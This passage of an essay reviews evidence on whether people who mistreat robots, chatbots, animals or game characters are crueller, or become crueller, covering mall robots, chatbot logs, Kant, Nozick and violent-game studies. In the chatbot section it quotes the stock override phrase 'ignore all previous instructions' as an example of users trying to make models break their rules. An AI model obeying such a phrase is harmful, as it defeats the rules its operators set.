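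A sadist knows from the start that he can't hurt a robot dog, which counts against the assumption that he would get much satisfaction from beating it. Sadism might even be less common among people who enjoy beating robots than observers suppose, because real sadists would find it disappointing.

However, the participants who learned that their noise blasts had barely annoyed anyone had tried to hurt a real person and failed. Someone who buys a whimpering robot doesn't expect to hurt it, but he may be able to imagine that it suffers, as people imagine the suffering of characters in a film. Chester's experiment doesn't show whether sadists enjoy imagined suffering.

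### Robots, tweets and a cartoon frog

Few studies compare the personalities of people who mistreat robots, chatbots or game characters with those of people who don't, and most of these studies are small. Much of the recent research, including the studies by Yang and colleagues, is about people who watch the abuse.

*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) comes closest to testing the evidence claim directly. The researchers chose 40 Twitter users who had tweeted at one of two humanlike robots, Bina48 and Sophia. Half had been abusive to the robot. They then looked at 50 tweets by each user from around the same time. Users who had abused a robot were abusive in 15% of these tweets on average, and the others in 3%. The difference was 1.07 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions of psychology.

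The result supports the evidence claim, but it has two main weaknesses. First, all the tweets came from around the time of the message to the robot. As Strait and colleagues point out, the abusive users may have been going through a difficult time, in which case the tweets reflect a mood rather than their character. Tweets from a year earlier would have helped to distinguish the two. Second, the researchers counted a wide range of remarks as abuse, from threats of violence to sexual comments and calling the robot stupid. People who are habitually crude online could produce the same pattern without enjoying cruelty. The abusive users also varied widely, with a standard deviation as large as their average, so some may have been civil nearly all the time.

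In *Behavioral Evidence of Everyday Sadism in a Novel Sample of Chilean Students* (Córdova, Delgado and Fernández, 2018), students played a game in which they used ten buttons to liquefy a cartoon frog in a blender, and then said how much fun it was. They also rated a compilation of game characters dying, scenes from the stunt programme *Jackass* and a video of practical jokes on strangers. Among the 30 students in the final sample, the combined ratings correlated at 0.50 with scores on a sadism questionnaire. The correlations with psychopathy (0.32) and empathic concern (−0.27) were in the expected direction but were not significant.

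With only 30 people, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about 0.17 to 0.73. The combined score also mixes the frog with real people who were in pain or being made fools of, so it isn't clear that sadistic students particularly enjoyed the frog. And every student had to play the game, so the study can't show who would have chosen to play it. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that sadists are bored by anything that can't suffer. Córdova and colleagues also cite research by Tobias Greitemeyer, who found that people with more everyday sadism spend more time on violent video games.

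Some researchers have studied sympathy for robots rather than abuse of them. *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (2024) describes an experiment in which 220 people met a robot that needed help. Five personality traits together accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much empathy people said they felt for it. Agreeableness, a tendency to be warm and considerate, was the only trait that was a significant predictor by itself. This fits the finding by Darling, Nandy and Breazeal that people with more empathic concern hesitated longer before striking a toy robot. Considerate people therefore seem somewhat more inclined to feel for robots, but feeling nothing for a robot is very different from beating one for fun.

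Sadism may also show in how people treat ordinary objects. *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, a study of fire-setting, cites evidence that people who enjoy hurting others are more likely to vandalise things for pleasure. Objects can't suffer, so this lends the evidence claim some support. But vandals usually damage things that other people own or need, and a sadist may enjoy the thought of annoying them, so the finding may not apply to someone who smashes his own robot in private.

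Personality only partly explains how people treat robots. Yang and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bartneck and Hu, which found that a robot's apparent intelligence affected how destructively people behaved towards it. If someone would smash a robot that seems stupid but spare one that seems clever, an observer who sees only the smashing is likely to attribute too much of it to the person's character.

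### What cruelty to animals predicts

Researchers have studied cruelty to animals far more than cruelty to robots. Many people assume that animal cruelty leads to violence against people, or is at least a warning sign. In 1999 Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared 153 people prosecuted for cruelty by a Massachusetts animal protection society with 153 of their neighbours, matched for age and sex. Of those prosecuted, 37% had a record of violent crime, compared with 7% of the neighbours.

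The people who had abused animals also had more convictions for other crimes. Overall, 70% of them had some other criminal record, compared with 22% of their neighbours. They were no more likely to have abused an animal before committing a violent crime than afterwards. So cruelty to animals looked more like one of many ways these people broke the law than a first step towards violence.

Prosecutions also select for the worst cases. Milder cruelty is common, especially among boys. When Clifton Flynn surveyed 267 American students in the late 1990s, about a third of the men and a tenth of the women said they had abused an animal. Hardly any of them can have become violent criminals.

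In their 2009 critique, *Animal Abuse as a Sentinel for Human Violence*, Emily Patterson-Kane and Heather Piper accepted that violent offenders are more likely than other people to report having abused animals. But most violent offenders report no such abuse, and many nonviolent men do. They also found little research to support the usual explanations of the link, such as a general lack of empathy. They were worried because social workers and courts had begun to rely on the link.

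In a 2016 meta-analysis, Patterson-Kane combined studies that had comparison groups. About a third of the violent offenders had a history of animal abuse, compared with about a fifth of the others. The difference is real but much smaller than the one Arluke found. Results differ partly because researchers define abuse differently. Some count a boy who once shot a bird with an air rifle, while others count only repeated torture.

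In a 2013 meta-analysis, Glenn Walters tested whether animal cruelty is linked specifically to violence. He found that it was about as closely related to non-violent offending as to violent offending. If people hurt animals mainly because they enjoy the animals' suffering or don't mind it, one would expect a closer link with violence than with theft. Walters's result fits better with the view that people who are cruel to animals tend to be antisocial in general.

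### Why the link might not extend to robots

Whether any of this applies to robots depends on why cruelty to animals and violence go together. One possible reason is that some people don't care about suffering. To torture a dog, a person has to be indifferent to its pain, enjoy it or override his sympathy. Hitting a robot dog requires none of these, because the robot feels no pain. Gentle people therefore have much less reason to avoid hitting robots than to avoid torturing dogs. A larger share of the people who hit robots than of those who torture dogs should be gentle, which would weaken any correlation between hitting robots and violence.

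The link between animal cruelty and general antisociality wouldn't carry over neatly to robots either. Cruelty to animals is illegal in many places, and most people strongly disapprove of it, so someone who does it is unusually willing to break rules. A man who smashes his own robot at home breaks no law. Smashing a delivery robot in the street is illegal and might well predict other offences, but so might breaking a shop window, and the robot's apparent suffering wouldn't be what made the act informative.

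The evidence conflicts on whether people do these things because they enjoy others' suffering. Chester's noise experiment suggests sadists lose interest when nobody gets hurt, but the Chilean students' ratings suggest sadists may also enjoy cruelty on a screen. The Chilean study is far too small to settle the matter.

A bad temper is the most likely of these causes to apply to both cases. The married people who stabbed dolls were angry with someone, and Sparrow's man is in a rage when he smashes his robot dog. People can fly into a rage at things they don't believe can feel, such as a broken printer. So a man who often does this with his robot may be more likely than other people to hit a person or a real dog, even if he takes no pleasure in cruelty.

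## Records of how people treat robots and chatbots in everyday life

Personality studies cover only people whom researchers have asked to do something, but researchers and journalists have also recorded how people treat robots and chatbots unprompted, in shopping malls, universities, streets and chat logs. Mistreatment seems fairly common in some of these settings, though the records contain little about the character of those responsible.

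### Children in a shopping mall

The best-known records come from a shopping complex in Osaka, where researchers sent a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2 along the hallways. When someone blocked its path, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went the other way. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes children who persistently got in its way, and some who insulted, kicked or punched it. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that one child called the robot an idiot eight times, and that a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

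The abuse happened mostly when the children were in groups with no adults nearby. The researchers therefore programmed the robot to estimate its risk of being abused from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the hallway was, and whether the people around it were taller than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a crowd or a taller person, and abuse became less frequent. Many of the children probably knew that an adult would tell them to stop.

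Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had seriously abused a robot, such as by punching it or bending the joints of its arms and head, to ask why they did it. Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) quotes the researchers' definition of abuse, which covers any frequently repeated offence, in words or actions, against the robot's role or its humanlike characteristics. Over 13 days, they obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine.

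Seventeen of the 23 described the robot as humanlike, and only three described it as machinelike. About half thought their actions were stressful or painful for it. Most said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it.

Unlike Sparrow's man with the bat, some of the children believed they were hurting a victim and carried on. That may make their behaviour worse, although a five-year-old may also say that a teddy bear is sad, and some of these children may not have realised that the robot might mind until an adult asked. The researchers also didn't interview children who had left the robot alone. If half of those children also thought that it could suffer, the belief would not explain why some children abused it and others did not.

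In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) closely studied nine children and developed a four-stage model of how the abuse escalates: approaching the robot, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They checked the model against 12 hours of recordings of 522 children who came into the area, and 40 hours that included 363 children who physically abused the robot. Children were more likely to approach the robot when other children were there, and more likely to abuse it mildly or physically when another child had just done the same. Physical abuse tended to get worse when other children joined in or encouraged them.

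These are correlations, and children who visit a mall together may already be alike. In 40 hours of recordings, 363 children hit or kicked the robot or did something similar, which is about nine an hour. In a separate 12 hours of recordings, 522 children came near it, or about 44 an hour. If the two sets of recordings were comparable, which they may not have been, roughly one in five children who came near the robot treated it this way. That is too many for most of them to have been unusually cruel.

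### A robot with free cookies

Adults sometimes mistreat robots too. In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) tested whether people distrust offers that seem too generous. At a university in New Zealand, either a young man or a 58-centimetre humanoid robot called Nao called out to passers-by and offered them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. An experimenter sitting a few metres away secretly controlled the robot. The passers-by didn't know they were in an experiment.

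Twenty-one people stole cookies from the robot. Nine touched it uninvited, and eight of them repeatedly pressed its power button. The robot responded, "Do not touch me" or "Do not take a cookie without my permission". Two people quickly walked away on hearing this, but most of the others were amused and touched the robot more, until the experimenters told them to stop. Nobody stole from the man or abused him.

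The contrast is partly due to the difference in sample size. The final sample included 116 people who interacted with the robot, and another 388 noticed it but ignored it. About 4% of the people who noticed it stole a cookie, and fewer than 2% touched the robot. Only about 125 people interacted with the man or ignored him. If they had treated him as people treated the robot, there would have been about five thefts and two unwanted touches. The absence of theft therefore probably reflects a real difference, but the absence of touching could easily be due to chance.

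People who steal from a robot aren't necessarily cruel to it. Taking cookies from a small robot is much like taking them from an unattended tub, and a thief had less reason to fear being chased. The people who laughed at the robot's protests and carried on are closer to the cases that worry observers, but they may have laughed because a toy-sized robot was giving them orders. The researchers did not interview them to find out.

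### Insults to chatbots

Reported rates of abuse toward chatbots vary enormously, mainly because researchers count different things. Chatbots leave a written record of everything users type, which should make abuse easier to measure.

Antonella De Angeli and Rollo Carpenter examined logs of Jabberwacky, a chatbot built for entertainment, and gave an early figure for the share of users' words that had to do with insults or offensive language. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) cites their finding.

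Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, asked eight gender studies students to rate messages to three systems on a scale from friendly to strongly abusive. Any rating from "impolite, mildly offensive" down to incitement to hatred counted as abuse. For two of the systems, the researchers picked conversations likely to contain abuse, so only the third gives an idea of the ordinary rate. That system was CarbonBot, a chatbot that tried to sell carbon offsets to air travellers.

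The largest recent study is Zeng, Hasan and He's *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026). They searched 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models, using a list of hostile phrases and the results of an automatic toxicity filter. They then checked samples of the flagged messages to estimate how many really mistreated the chatbot.

| Record | What counted | Rate |
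|---|---|---|
| Jabberwacky | Words related to insults or offensive language | 10% of words |
| CarbonBot (Cercas Curry and colleagues) | Anything from mildly offensive to hateful | 6.7% of ratings |
| 25 language models (Zeng and colleagues) | Anything that either method flagged | 5.0% of messages, 6.8% of conversations |
| The same models, after correction | Mistreatment aimed at the chatbot | 0.9% of messages |

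The corrected figure is much lower because most of the flagged messages were innocent or had another target. Only about 12% of the flagged profanity was abuse in the user's own voice. The rest included fiction, quotations and text users wanted translated or classified. Many other users asked the chatbot to write something toxic, which may be objectionable but isn't an attack on the chatbot.

Even the 0.9% figure includes many messages that have little to do with cruelty. The most common kinds of genuine mistreatment were attempts to make the model break its rules (0.35% of messages) and sexual coercion (0.32%). Someone who types "ignore all previous instructions" usually wants a forbidden answer and may not want to hurt anything.

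However, the methods missed some cases. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found that four were mistreatment in the broad sense. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come mostly from a website where people test and compare models, so the rate among people who use a chatbot for homework or recipes could be quite different.

None of these figures measures the share of people who abuse chatbots. A few users might write most of the insults, and 37% of the flagged messages exactly repeated an earlier one. Anthropic's decision to let Claude end abusive conversations also doesn't show how many people have such conversations.

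Harassing language seems to depend more on who uses a system than on what the system does. The share of conversations containing it ranged from 0.5% for one model to 7.2% for another, and most of this variation was present in the first message, before the model had replied. Some people evidently plan to send hostile or explicit messages and choose models they expect to accept them.

The target's apparent sex may matter too. In the *ConvAbuse* material, 92% of the abuse targeted the system itself, and sexual harassment was the most common type, at about 40%. Alana, a voice system with a female name and voice, received more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than either text system. Like the owner who beats only his black robot butler, some users may be expressing an attitude toward a group of people. But Alana also differed from the other systems in its purpose and users, so its voice may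 not fully explain the difference.

### Attacks on robots in public

The best-known robot attacked in public is hitchBOT, which Canadian researchers built to hitchhike. It could talk but not walk, so it depended on strangers to pick it up and drive it. It crossed Canada in 2014. In August 2015, about two weeks into a trip across the United States, someone destroyed it in Philadelphia. A video that supposedly showed the attack soon appeared, but CBC News reported doubts about whether it was real. Nobody knows who did it, so we can't tell whether the attacker was malicious, drunk, acting on a dare or hoping to sell the parts.

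News coverage can make such attacks seem more typical than they are. One vandal was enough to end hitchBOT's trip, but the robot had travelled thousands of miles because strangers were kind to it, as IEEE Spectrum points out. Its destruction also prompted an outpouring of sympathy.

More is known about two attacks that led to arrests. In September 2015, *The Japan Times* reported that police had arrested a drunk 60-year-old man who kicked a humanoid robot belonging to SoftBank in a rage. He was reportedly angry with a shop assistant. In 2017, *The Verge* reported the arrest of a drunk man who had knocked over a security robot in Mountain View, California. He reportedly said he wanted to test it. Both men might have behaved better sober, and the first might have kicked a display stand instead if there had been no robot.

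People also attack machines that look nothing like a living thing. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to several driverless Waymo cars. Few people would think they did it to make the cars suffer. If they had smashed a delivery robot with friendly electronic eyes for the same reasons, onlookers might have thought them cruel.

### Why people do it

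Curiosity is the motive with the most direct support, because many of the children in Osaka said it was their reason. A robot is a novelty, and blocking its path is an easy way to see what it will do. The Boston Dynamics employee who kicked Spot was also showing how a robot reacts, though as part of his job.

Testing limits is similar, except that the person wants to know how much he can get away with. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which a robot responded to children who blocked it. The children blocked it less often when it shouted and waved its arm in apparent fury, but not when it showed quiet anger or scolded them. If they had only wanted the liveliest reaction, fury should have encouraged them. They may have stopped because they had found the limit, or because the robot frightened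 them.

Showing off and peer pressure would explain why the children in Osaka copied and encouraged each other. A boy who kicks a robot while his friends cheer may care much more about his friends than about the robot, and might not touch it if he were alone.

Frustration is more common where people are trying to get something done. *This robot stinks!* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017) describes a study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of a delivery robot in a hospital. Nurses on one ward adjusted their routines to suit the robot and treated it well, while nurses on another treated it badly and locked it away when they could. The robot probably fitted the first ward's work better, since it seems unlikely that the hospital's callous nurses all worked on the second.

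Chat logs also contain signs of frustration. Zeng and colleagues found that attempts to break a model's rules cluster in the first message, whereas insults and threats build up over a conversation. Users were also more likely to turn hostile just after the model had apologised. Apologies often follow mistakes, so the mistake may be what annoyed them. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* offers a slightly different explanation, that people swear at a system when it behaves oddly and doesn't explain why. A person who behaved oddly in conversation without explaining why would also face some kind of rebuke.

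When a machine represents a company or an authority, a likely motive for mistreating it is resentment of its owner or the people who work with it. The man who kicked SoftBank's robot seems to have been angry with an employee, and resentment may also explain the hostility to surveillance robots that Sparrow defended. Such anger can be unfair or dangerous, but it is directed at people rather than at an imagined victim.

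The remaining motive, enjoyment of apparent distress, would best support the vice claim. Some of the children said that they enjoyed abusing the robot, about half thought that it suffered, and the students in New Zealand laughed at its protests. Nishiwaki and colleagues also mention an anecdotal report about boys who were aggressive towards another robot. Its angry expressions calmed them somewhat, but its other emotional expressions tended to make them more aggressive. If sadness had this effect, some of the boys may have liked seeing the robot sad, or they may have liked getting any reaction that carried no threat.

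### Missing information about the people

An observer could infer character from these records only if they also knew how people who mistreat robots treat people and animals, and how that compares with everyone else. The people who stole the cookies left without giving their names, and the chat logs include no personality tests. Strait and colleagues' small comparison of Twitter users comes closer to providing this information.

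Records also miss most of what happens in private. People encountered the hitchhiking robot and the robot in the mall in public, where friends, alcohol and a passing mood all influence behaviour. A man who regularly beats a robot dog at home, alone and sober, has fewer of these excuses, but he is also the person researchers are least likely to observe.

The mall would be a good place to start filling the gap. Researchers could ask teachers who knew nothing about the robot which children bully their classmates, then check whether those children were more likely to kick it. It would be especially useful to know which children came back to kick it after their friends had left.

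## Whether practice on look-alikes makes people crueller

The children in Osaka who kicked a robot may have been no crueller than other children when they started, but according to the training claim, kicking it could make them crueller. Unlike the vice claim, the training claim fails if the kicking doesn't affect how the children later treat people and animals.

### Kant and the old dog

Kant gave the best-known version of the training claim in his lectures on ethics. He denied animals moral status because he thought only rational beings can be owed anything. But he said that a master ought to keep a dog that has served him faithfully until it dies, even once it is too old to work. If the master shoots it, he doesn't wrong the dog, but he damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show to other people. Kant warns that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with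 men."

Flattery sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that regularly treating animals badly makes us more likely to treat people badly, and the second is that we ought to avoid doing things that have this effect. Hardly anyone would reject the second premise, so the argument depends on the first, which is a claim about psychology.

Kant supported this claim mostly with anecdotes. He mentions that in England butchers and doctors did not sit on juries, because they were used to the sight of death. He also describes William Hogarth's engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), in which a boy who torments animals grows up to be a murderer. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument* notes that early animal protection laws were based on the same reasoning.

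In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says people owe it to themselves not to be cruel to animals. He writes that a person's cruelty to animals "dulls his shared feeling of their suffering" (quoted in Svoboda, *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*). He thinks that this feeling helps people behave well towards each other, and that they therefore have a duty not to weaken it. In the same passage, he objects to the wanton destruction of crystals and plants, which feel nothing, because it weakens our disposition to love something without wanting to use it.

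Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, argues that only Kant's lectures rest on a doubtful psychological claim. He notes that they survive as students' notes, which Kant never authorised, and that the later argument forbids torturing an animal even if no other person is ever affected. This only partly removes the problem, because the later argument still assumes that cruelty dulls sympathy. If a man could torture animals all his life and stay as sympathetic as ever, it would be hard to say how he had failed in this duty.

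In the lectures Kant also says, "We can judge the heart of a man by his treatment of animals." This is the evidence claim, and he moves between the two claims without noting the difference.

Earlier writers made both claims. Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria*, a Roman work on rhetoric, mentions a boy whom an Athenian court condemned for plucking out the eyes of quails. He supposes that the judges took this as a sign that the boy had a perverted character and would hurt many people if he grew up. Thomas Aquinas, in a passage translated in *Of God and His Creatures*, is closer to the training claim. He explains that the Bible forbids some cruelty to animals partly so that people won't go on to do the same to each other.

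Locke, writing about education in the 1690s, had watched children torment young birds and butterflies with apparent pleasure. He feared the habit would "harden their minds even towards men". He approved of a mother who let her daughters have dogs, squirrels and birds but scolded them if they neglected the animals. He also advised parents judging a child's misdeed to consider both what it showed about the child ("what root it springs from") and what it might train the child to do ("what habit it is like to establish").

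### Nozick's baseball bat

The philosopher Robert Nozick questioned the training claim in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines that snapping your fingers to some music would kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owns. Some people say you shouldn't do it because such acts brutalise you and make you more likely to kill people. Nozick asks why they would. He argues that if it is perfectly all right to do anything at all to an animal, then someone who sees the difference between animals and people should be able to kill animals without becoming a danger to anyone. Likewise, a person who enjoys hitting a baseball squarely with a bat isn't much more likely to hit somebody's head.

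Nozick grants that only evidence can settle whether cruelty to animals makes people crueller to each other. But he argues that people who deny that animals matter in themselves need to explain why it would. If animals do matter, as he thinks, the explanation would be that someone who tortures a dog gets used to ignoring real suffering. That explanation doesn't apply to a robot that can't suffer.

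One reply to Nozick is that a baseball shows no signs of pain, so hitting it doesn't require anyone to suppress sympathy. Kant was worried about a feeling, and people's feelings don't always match the distinctions they can draw. A person may know that a whimper comes from a loudspeaker and still have to suppress some sympathy to carry on. If he does that every day, he may become less sympathetic.

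Nozick also asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. In 2009 Amy Fitzgerald and colleagues looked at arrests in 581 American counties and found that slaughterhouse jobs were linked to more arrests for violent crime than jobs in comparable industries were. But they compared counties, not people, so they could not show that slaughterhouse workers committed the crimes.

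There is better evidence that practice can dull a reaction. In 2007 Yawei Cheng and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 doctors who practised acupuncture and 14 non-acupuncturists while they watched needles going into someone's body. Areas that normally respond to another person's pain were active only in the non-acupuncturists. The acupuncturists' dulled reaction isn't a sign of cruelty, because they have learned that these needles do little harm. They may react as strongly as anyone else to a car accident.

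The training claim therefore holds only if practice on look-alikes dulls people's reactions to real suffering and those duller reactions make them behave worse. Svoboda questions the second condition using one of Kant's own examples, a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to others' suffering but helps people because he thinks it is his duty. Such a man may find his duty harder than a warm person would, but he can still do it. Most people are probably less reliable than he is, however. In the experiment with electric shocks described earlier, students who were less bothered by others' pain gave somewhat more shocks.

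### What changes when the target is a robot

Flattery applies Kant's argument to robots that look and behave as if they were sentient. The philosopher Paula Sweeney objects that people believe an animal's cries come from pain, but don't believe this about a robot's. People who smashed robots would then be getting used to smashing things that don't feel, and would have no reason to extend the habit to things that do.

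Flattery replies that people's moral reactions depend more on how a thing behaves than on what they believe about it. He describes workshops in which the robot researcher Kate Darling had groups of people play with Pleos, which are baby dinosaur robots, for about 45 minutes. She then told them to punish the robots and, after that, to destroy them. All the participants refused to destroy their Pleos, although they knew that the robots felt nothing.

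This is good evidence that robots can trigger sympathy even in people who know that robots can't suffer, but it doesn't show that overriding the sympathy has any effect afterwards. Horror fans regularly override their fear while watching films, and they would presumably still be terrified of a burglar.

Whether kicking a robot dog makes someone crueller depends largely on whether they learn to ignore whimpers in general or only that robot's whimpers. Suppose a man learns to ignore his smoke alarm because it goes off whenever he makes toast. This is dangerous because the alarm will sound the same when the house is on fire. If he learns to ignore his neighbour's car alarm instead, he will still get out of bed for the smoke alarm. A person is more likely to learn to ignore whimpers in general if the robot is very lifelike, and if they are too young to tell it from a real dog.

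The robot's appearance also matters. Strait and colleagues cite research in which people's empathy for robots declined steadily as the robots looked less human. If people dull their empathy by suppressing it, a person who kicks a robot vacuum cleaner gets little practice, because they have little empathy to suppress.

Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019) suggest in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it* that young children may be the most affected, because their characters are still forming. They also suggest that a robot that struggles, tries to flee and asks bystanders for help might affect people more strongly than a character in a book or film.

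### Violent video games

Video games provide the most evidence about practice on look-alikes, because millions of people have spent years shooting simulated people. Researchers have mostly studied whether players become more aggressive, counting anything from fights at school to giving a stranger a loud blast of noise in a laboratory as aggression.

In a 2010 meta-analysis that included every kind of study, Craig Anderson and colleagues concluded that violent games make people more aggressive. In 2015 Christopher Ferguson combined 101 studies of children and teenagers and found a much weaker link. Both meta-analyses included studies that measured gaming and aggression at the same time, which can't show whether games make people aggressive or aggressive people like violent games.

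Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, are better at separating the two. In 2018, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 of them, covering more than 17,000 young people, to test whether playing violent games predicted later physical aggression after accounting for earlier aggression. Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Ferguson did a similar analysis in 2020.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Size of the link (0 = none, 1 = perfect) |
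|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2010 | All designs | 0.19 |
| Ferguson, 2015 | All designs, under-18s | 0.06 |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2018 | Longitudinal | 0.08 |
| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | Longitudinal | 0.06 |

If the link is causal, the 0.08 figure means that teenagers who play violent games one standard deviation more than average end up 0.08 standard deviations more aggressive than they would otherwise have been. If aggression scores follow a bell curve and 5% of teenagers who play an average amount score above some cutoff, about 5.9% of those who play more would score above it, or nine more in every thousand.

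Prescott and colleagues think an effect like this is worth taking seriously, and in a large country nine extra aggressive teenagers in every thousand would add up to a lot. Drummond and colleagues think effects this small are indistinguishable from noise. Their doubt is reasonable, because researchers can't measure earlier aggression perfectly. If aggressive boys are drawn to violent games, some of that attraction will still look like an effect of the games even after researchers adjust for earlier aggression.

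Most of the disagreement is now about how to describe similar results. Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele reanalysed the competing meta-analyses in 2019 and concluded from all of them that violent games increase aggressive behaviour in the great majority of settings, but almost always by very little. That conclusion still depends on the original studies being sound. In 2017 Joseph Hilgard and colleagues found signs that experiments with striking results were more likely to be published. After they corrected for this, the short-term effect on aggressive behaviour in Anderson's experiments was very small.

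One careful later study found no link between playing violent video games and aggression in teenagers. In 2019 Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and asked their parents or carers how aggressive the teenagers were. They judged how violent each game was by its official age rating rather than the players' opinions, and fixed their analysis plan before they saw the data. The survey took place at a single time, so it couldn't have shown whether the games cause aggression, but a strong effect should have produced a link.

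### Does killing game characters dull empathy?

Aggression may be the wrong thing to measure, because the training claim is about becoming indifferent to suffering. Nicholas Carnagey, Anderson and Brad Bushman tested for indifference more directly in 2007. They had 257 students play a violent or a nonviolent game for 20 minutes, then showed them footage of real violence. The violent-game players had a lower heart rate and sweated less during the footage. This fits the claim, but their reactions were measured only minutes after the game and may have returned to normal within hours.

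In 2023 Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues published an experiment that comes much closer to what Kant had in mind. They had 89 young men with little experience of violent games play *Grand Theft Auto V* for seven hours over two weeks. Half had to kill as many characters as they could, and killed about 2,800 each on average. The others photographed characters in a version without the violence. Before and after the two weeks, the researchers scanned the men's brains while another person appeared to receive painful electric shocks.

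Killing thousands of characters made no detectable difference to how the men's brains responded to the other person's pain, or to how much empathy they reported. The researchers' statistical tests gave more support to there being no effect than to there being one. An earlier German experiment by Simone Kühn and colleagues assigned 77 adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V* daily for two months, to play *The Sims 3*, or to play nothing, and also found no lasting change in aggression or empathy.

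These experiments are good evidence that ordinary violent play doesn't quickly make adults callous. They can't rule out the small effects reported in the meta-analyses, because 77 or 89 people are too few to detect them reliably. The men in Lengersdorff's experiment were also following instructions and had no particular reason to enjoy their victims' pain, whereas the man who buys a whimpering robot dog to beat chose his hobby.

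The most famous example offered to show that practice does make people crueller comes from armies. The American military historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in combat. Dave Grossman, a former soldier, argues that the army later overcame this reluctance by replacing round targets with human-shaped ones that pop up and fall over. But historians have serious doubts about Marshall's figures. Even if Grossman is right, soldiers practise because they want to be able to shoot people, and their officers order them to do it, whereas a player who treats the game as a game isn't preparing to hurt anyone.

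A robot might still have more influence than a screen. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, an article by a robot researcher, points out that people respond differently to a machine that shares their physical space, partly because they are primed to react to movement. Sparrow says roboticists can't easily dismiss the training claim, since those who build educational robots assume that what people learn from a robot will shape how they behave later. But teaching a child arithmetic with a robot is different from changing her character by accident, because she wants to use the arithmetic elsewhere and her teachers encourage her to.

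### Rudeness to robots and voice assistants

Many people believe that rudeness towards machines spreads. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 24 people acted out service encounters with polite and rude robots. Afterwards, 20 of them disapproved of being rude even to a rude robot, mainly because it might affect other people or the person being rude. Half also thought such rudeness was understandable to some extent.

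Parents have had the same worry about voice assistants. Amazon and Google responded with optional features that encourage children to say "please" and "thank you", according to BBC Science Focus. The article also mentions a man who noticed a colleague repeatedly abusing the company's chatbot and wondered whether to treat it as a personnel matter. The researcher couldn't tell him, because nobody has a solid answer yet on whether such behaviour carries over to people. Flattery likewise knew of no study showing a causal link between treating robots badly and treating people badly.

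The most informative experiment with children tested a harmless habit. In 2021 Alexis Hiniker and colleagues at the University of Washington had 22 children aged five to ten talk to an animated character on a tablet. The character sometimes began speaking very slowly, and it taught the children to say "bungo" to speed it up. Later a parent and a researcher each spoke slowly to the child to see whether the child would try "bungo" on them.

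About two-thirds of the children used the word with their parent, but fewer than one in five used it with the researcher. So a way of talking to a machine can carry over to people within a day. But many of those who said it to their parents seemed to be sharing a joke, and most of the children knew not to use it with a stranger. Nozick expected his readers to draw the same sort of distinction. A child who barks orders at a smart speaker may similarly know not to do it to a teacher. However, "bungo" was new and funny, and a habit of barking orders might be harder to notice and therefore harder to confine to machines.

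Nathan Burton and James Gaskin surveyed 274 adults in 2019 and found no significant relationship between how respondents treated digital assistants and how they treated other people. This counts somewhat against the claim that practice on look-alikes makes people crueller, but people may not report their own rudeness accurately, and probably few of the respondents had been cruel to a digital assistant.

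Strait and colleagues found a relationship between insulting robots and being rude to people among Twitter users, but to test the training claim they would have to know whether the users became ruder to people after they began insulting robots.

Machines may also affect how people see each other even when no one mistreats a machine. In experiments published in 2024, Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill found that people who had seen machines with apparently humanlike feelings then thought of real people as somewhat less human and were more willing to accept poor treatment of workers. If this is right, treating a robot as if it were a person might also carry a risk. This process differs from the one Kant described, though, because the participants did not have to stifle any sympathy.

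### Whether venting on a machine spares people

Some people claim the opposite, that someone who takes his anger out on a robot will be gentler with his family. BBC Science Focus raises the possibility that lifelike robots could be a healthy outlet for violence. As Sparrow notes, this is also a claim about cause and effect. If nothing done to a robot can influence how people behave elsewhere, this defence fails too.

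Bushman tested the idea in 2002 with 600 students. Each wrote an essay, which came back with insulting comments supposedly written by another student. Some of them then hit a punching bag while looking at a picture of the supposed critic. Others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes. All of them could then blast the supposed critic with noise.

The students who hit a punching bag while picturing their critic were the angriest and most aggressive afterwards, and those who sat quietly were the least aggressive. This is the opposite of what we would expect if venting worked. Hitting the bag seems to have kept the students' minds on the insult. A man who pictures his boss while he beats a robot is doing much the same thing.

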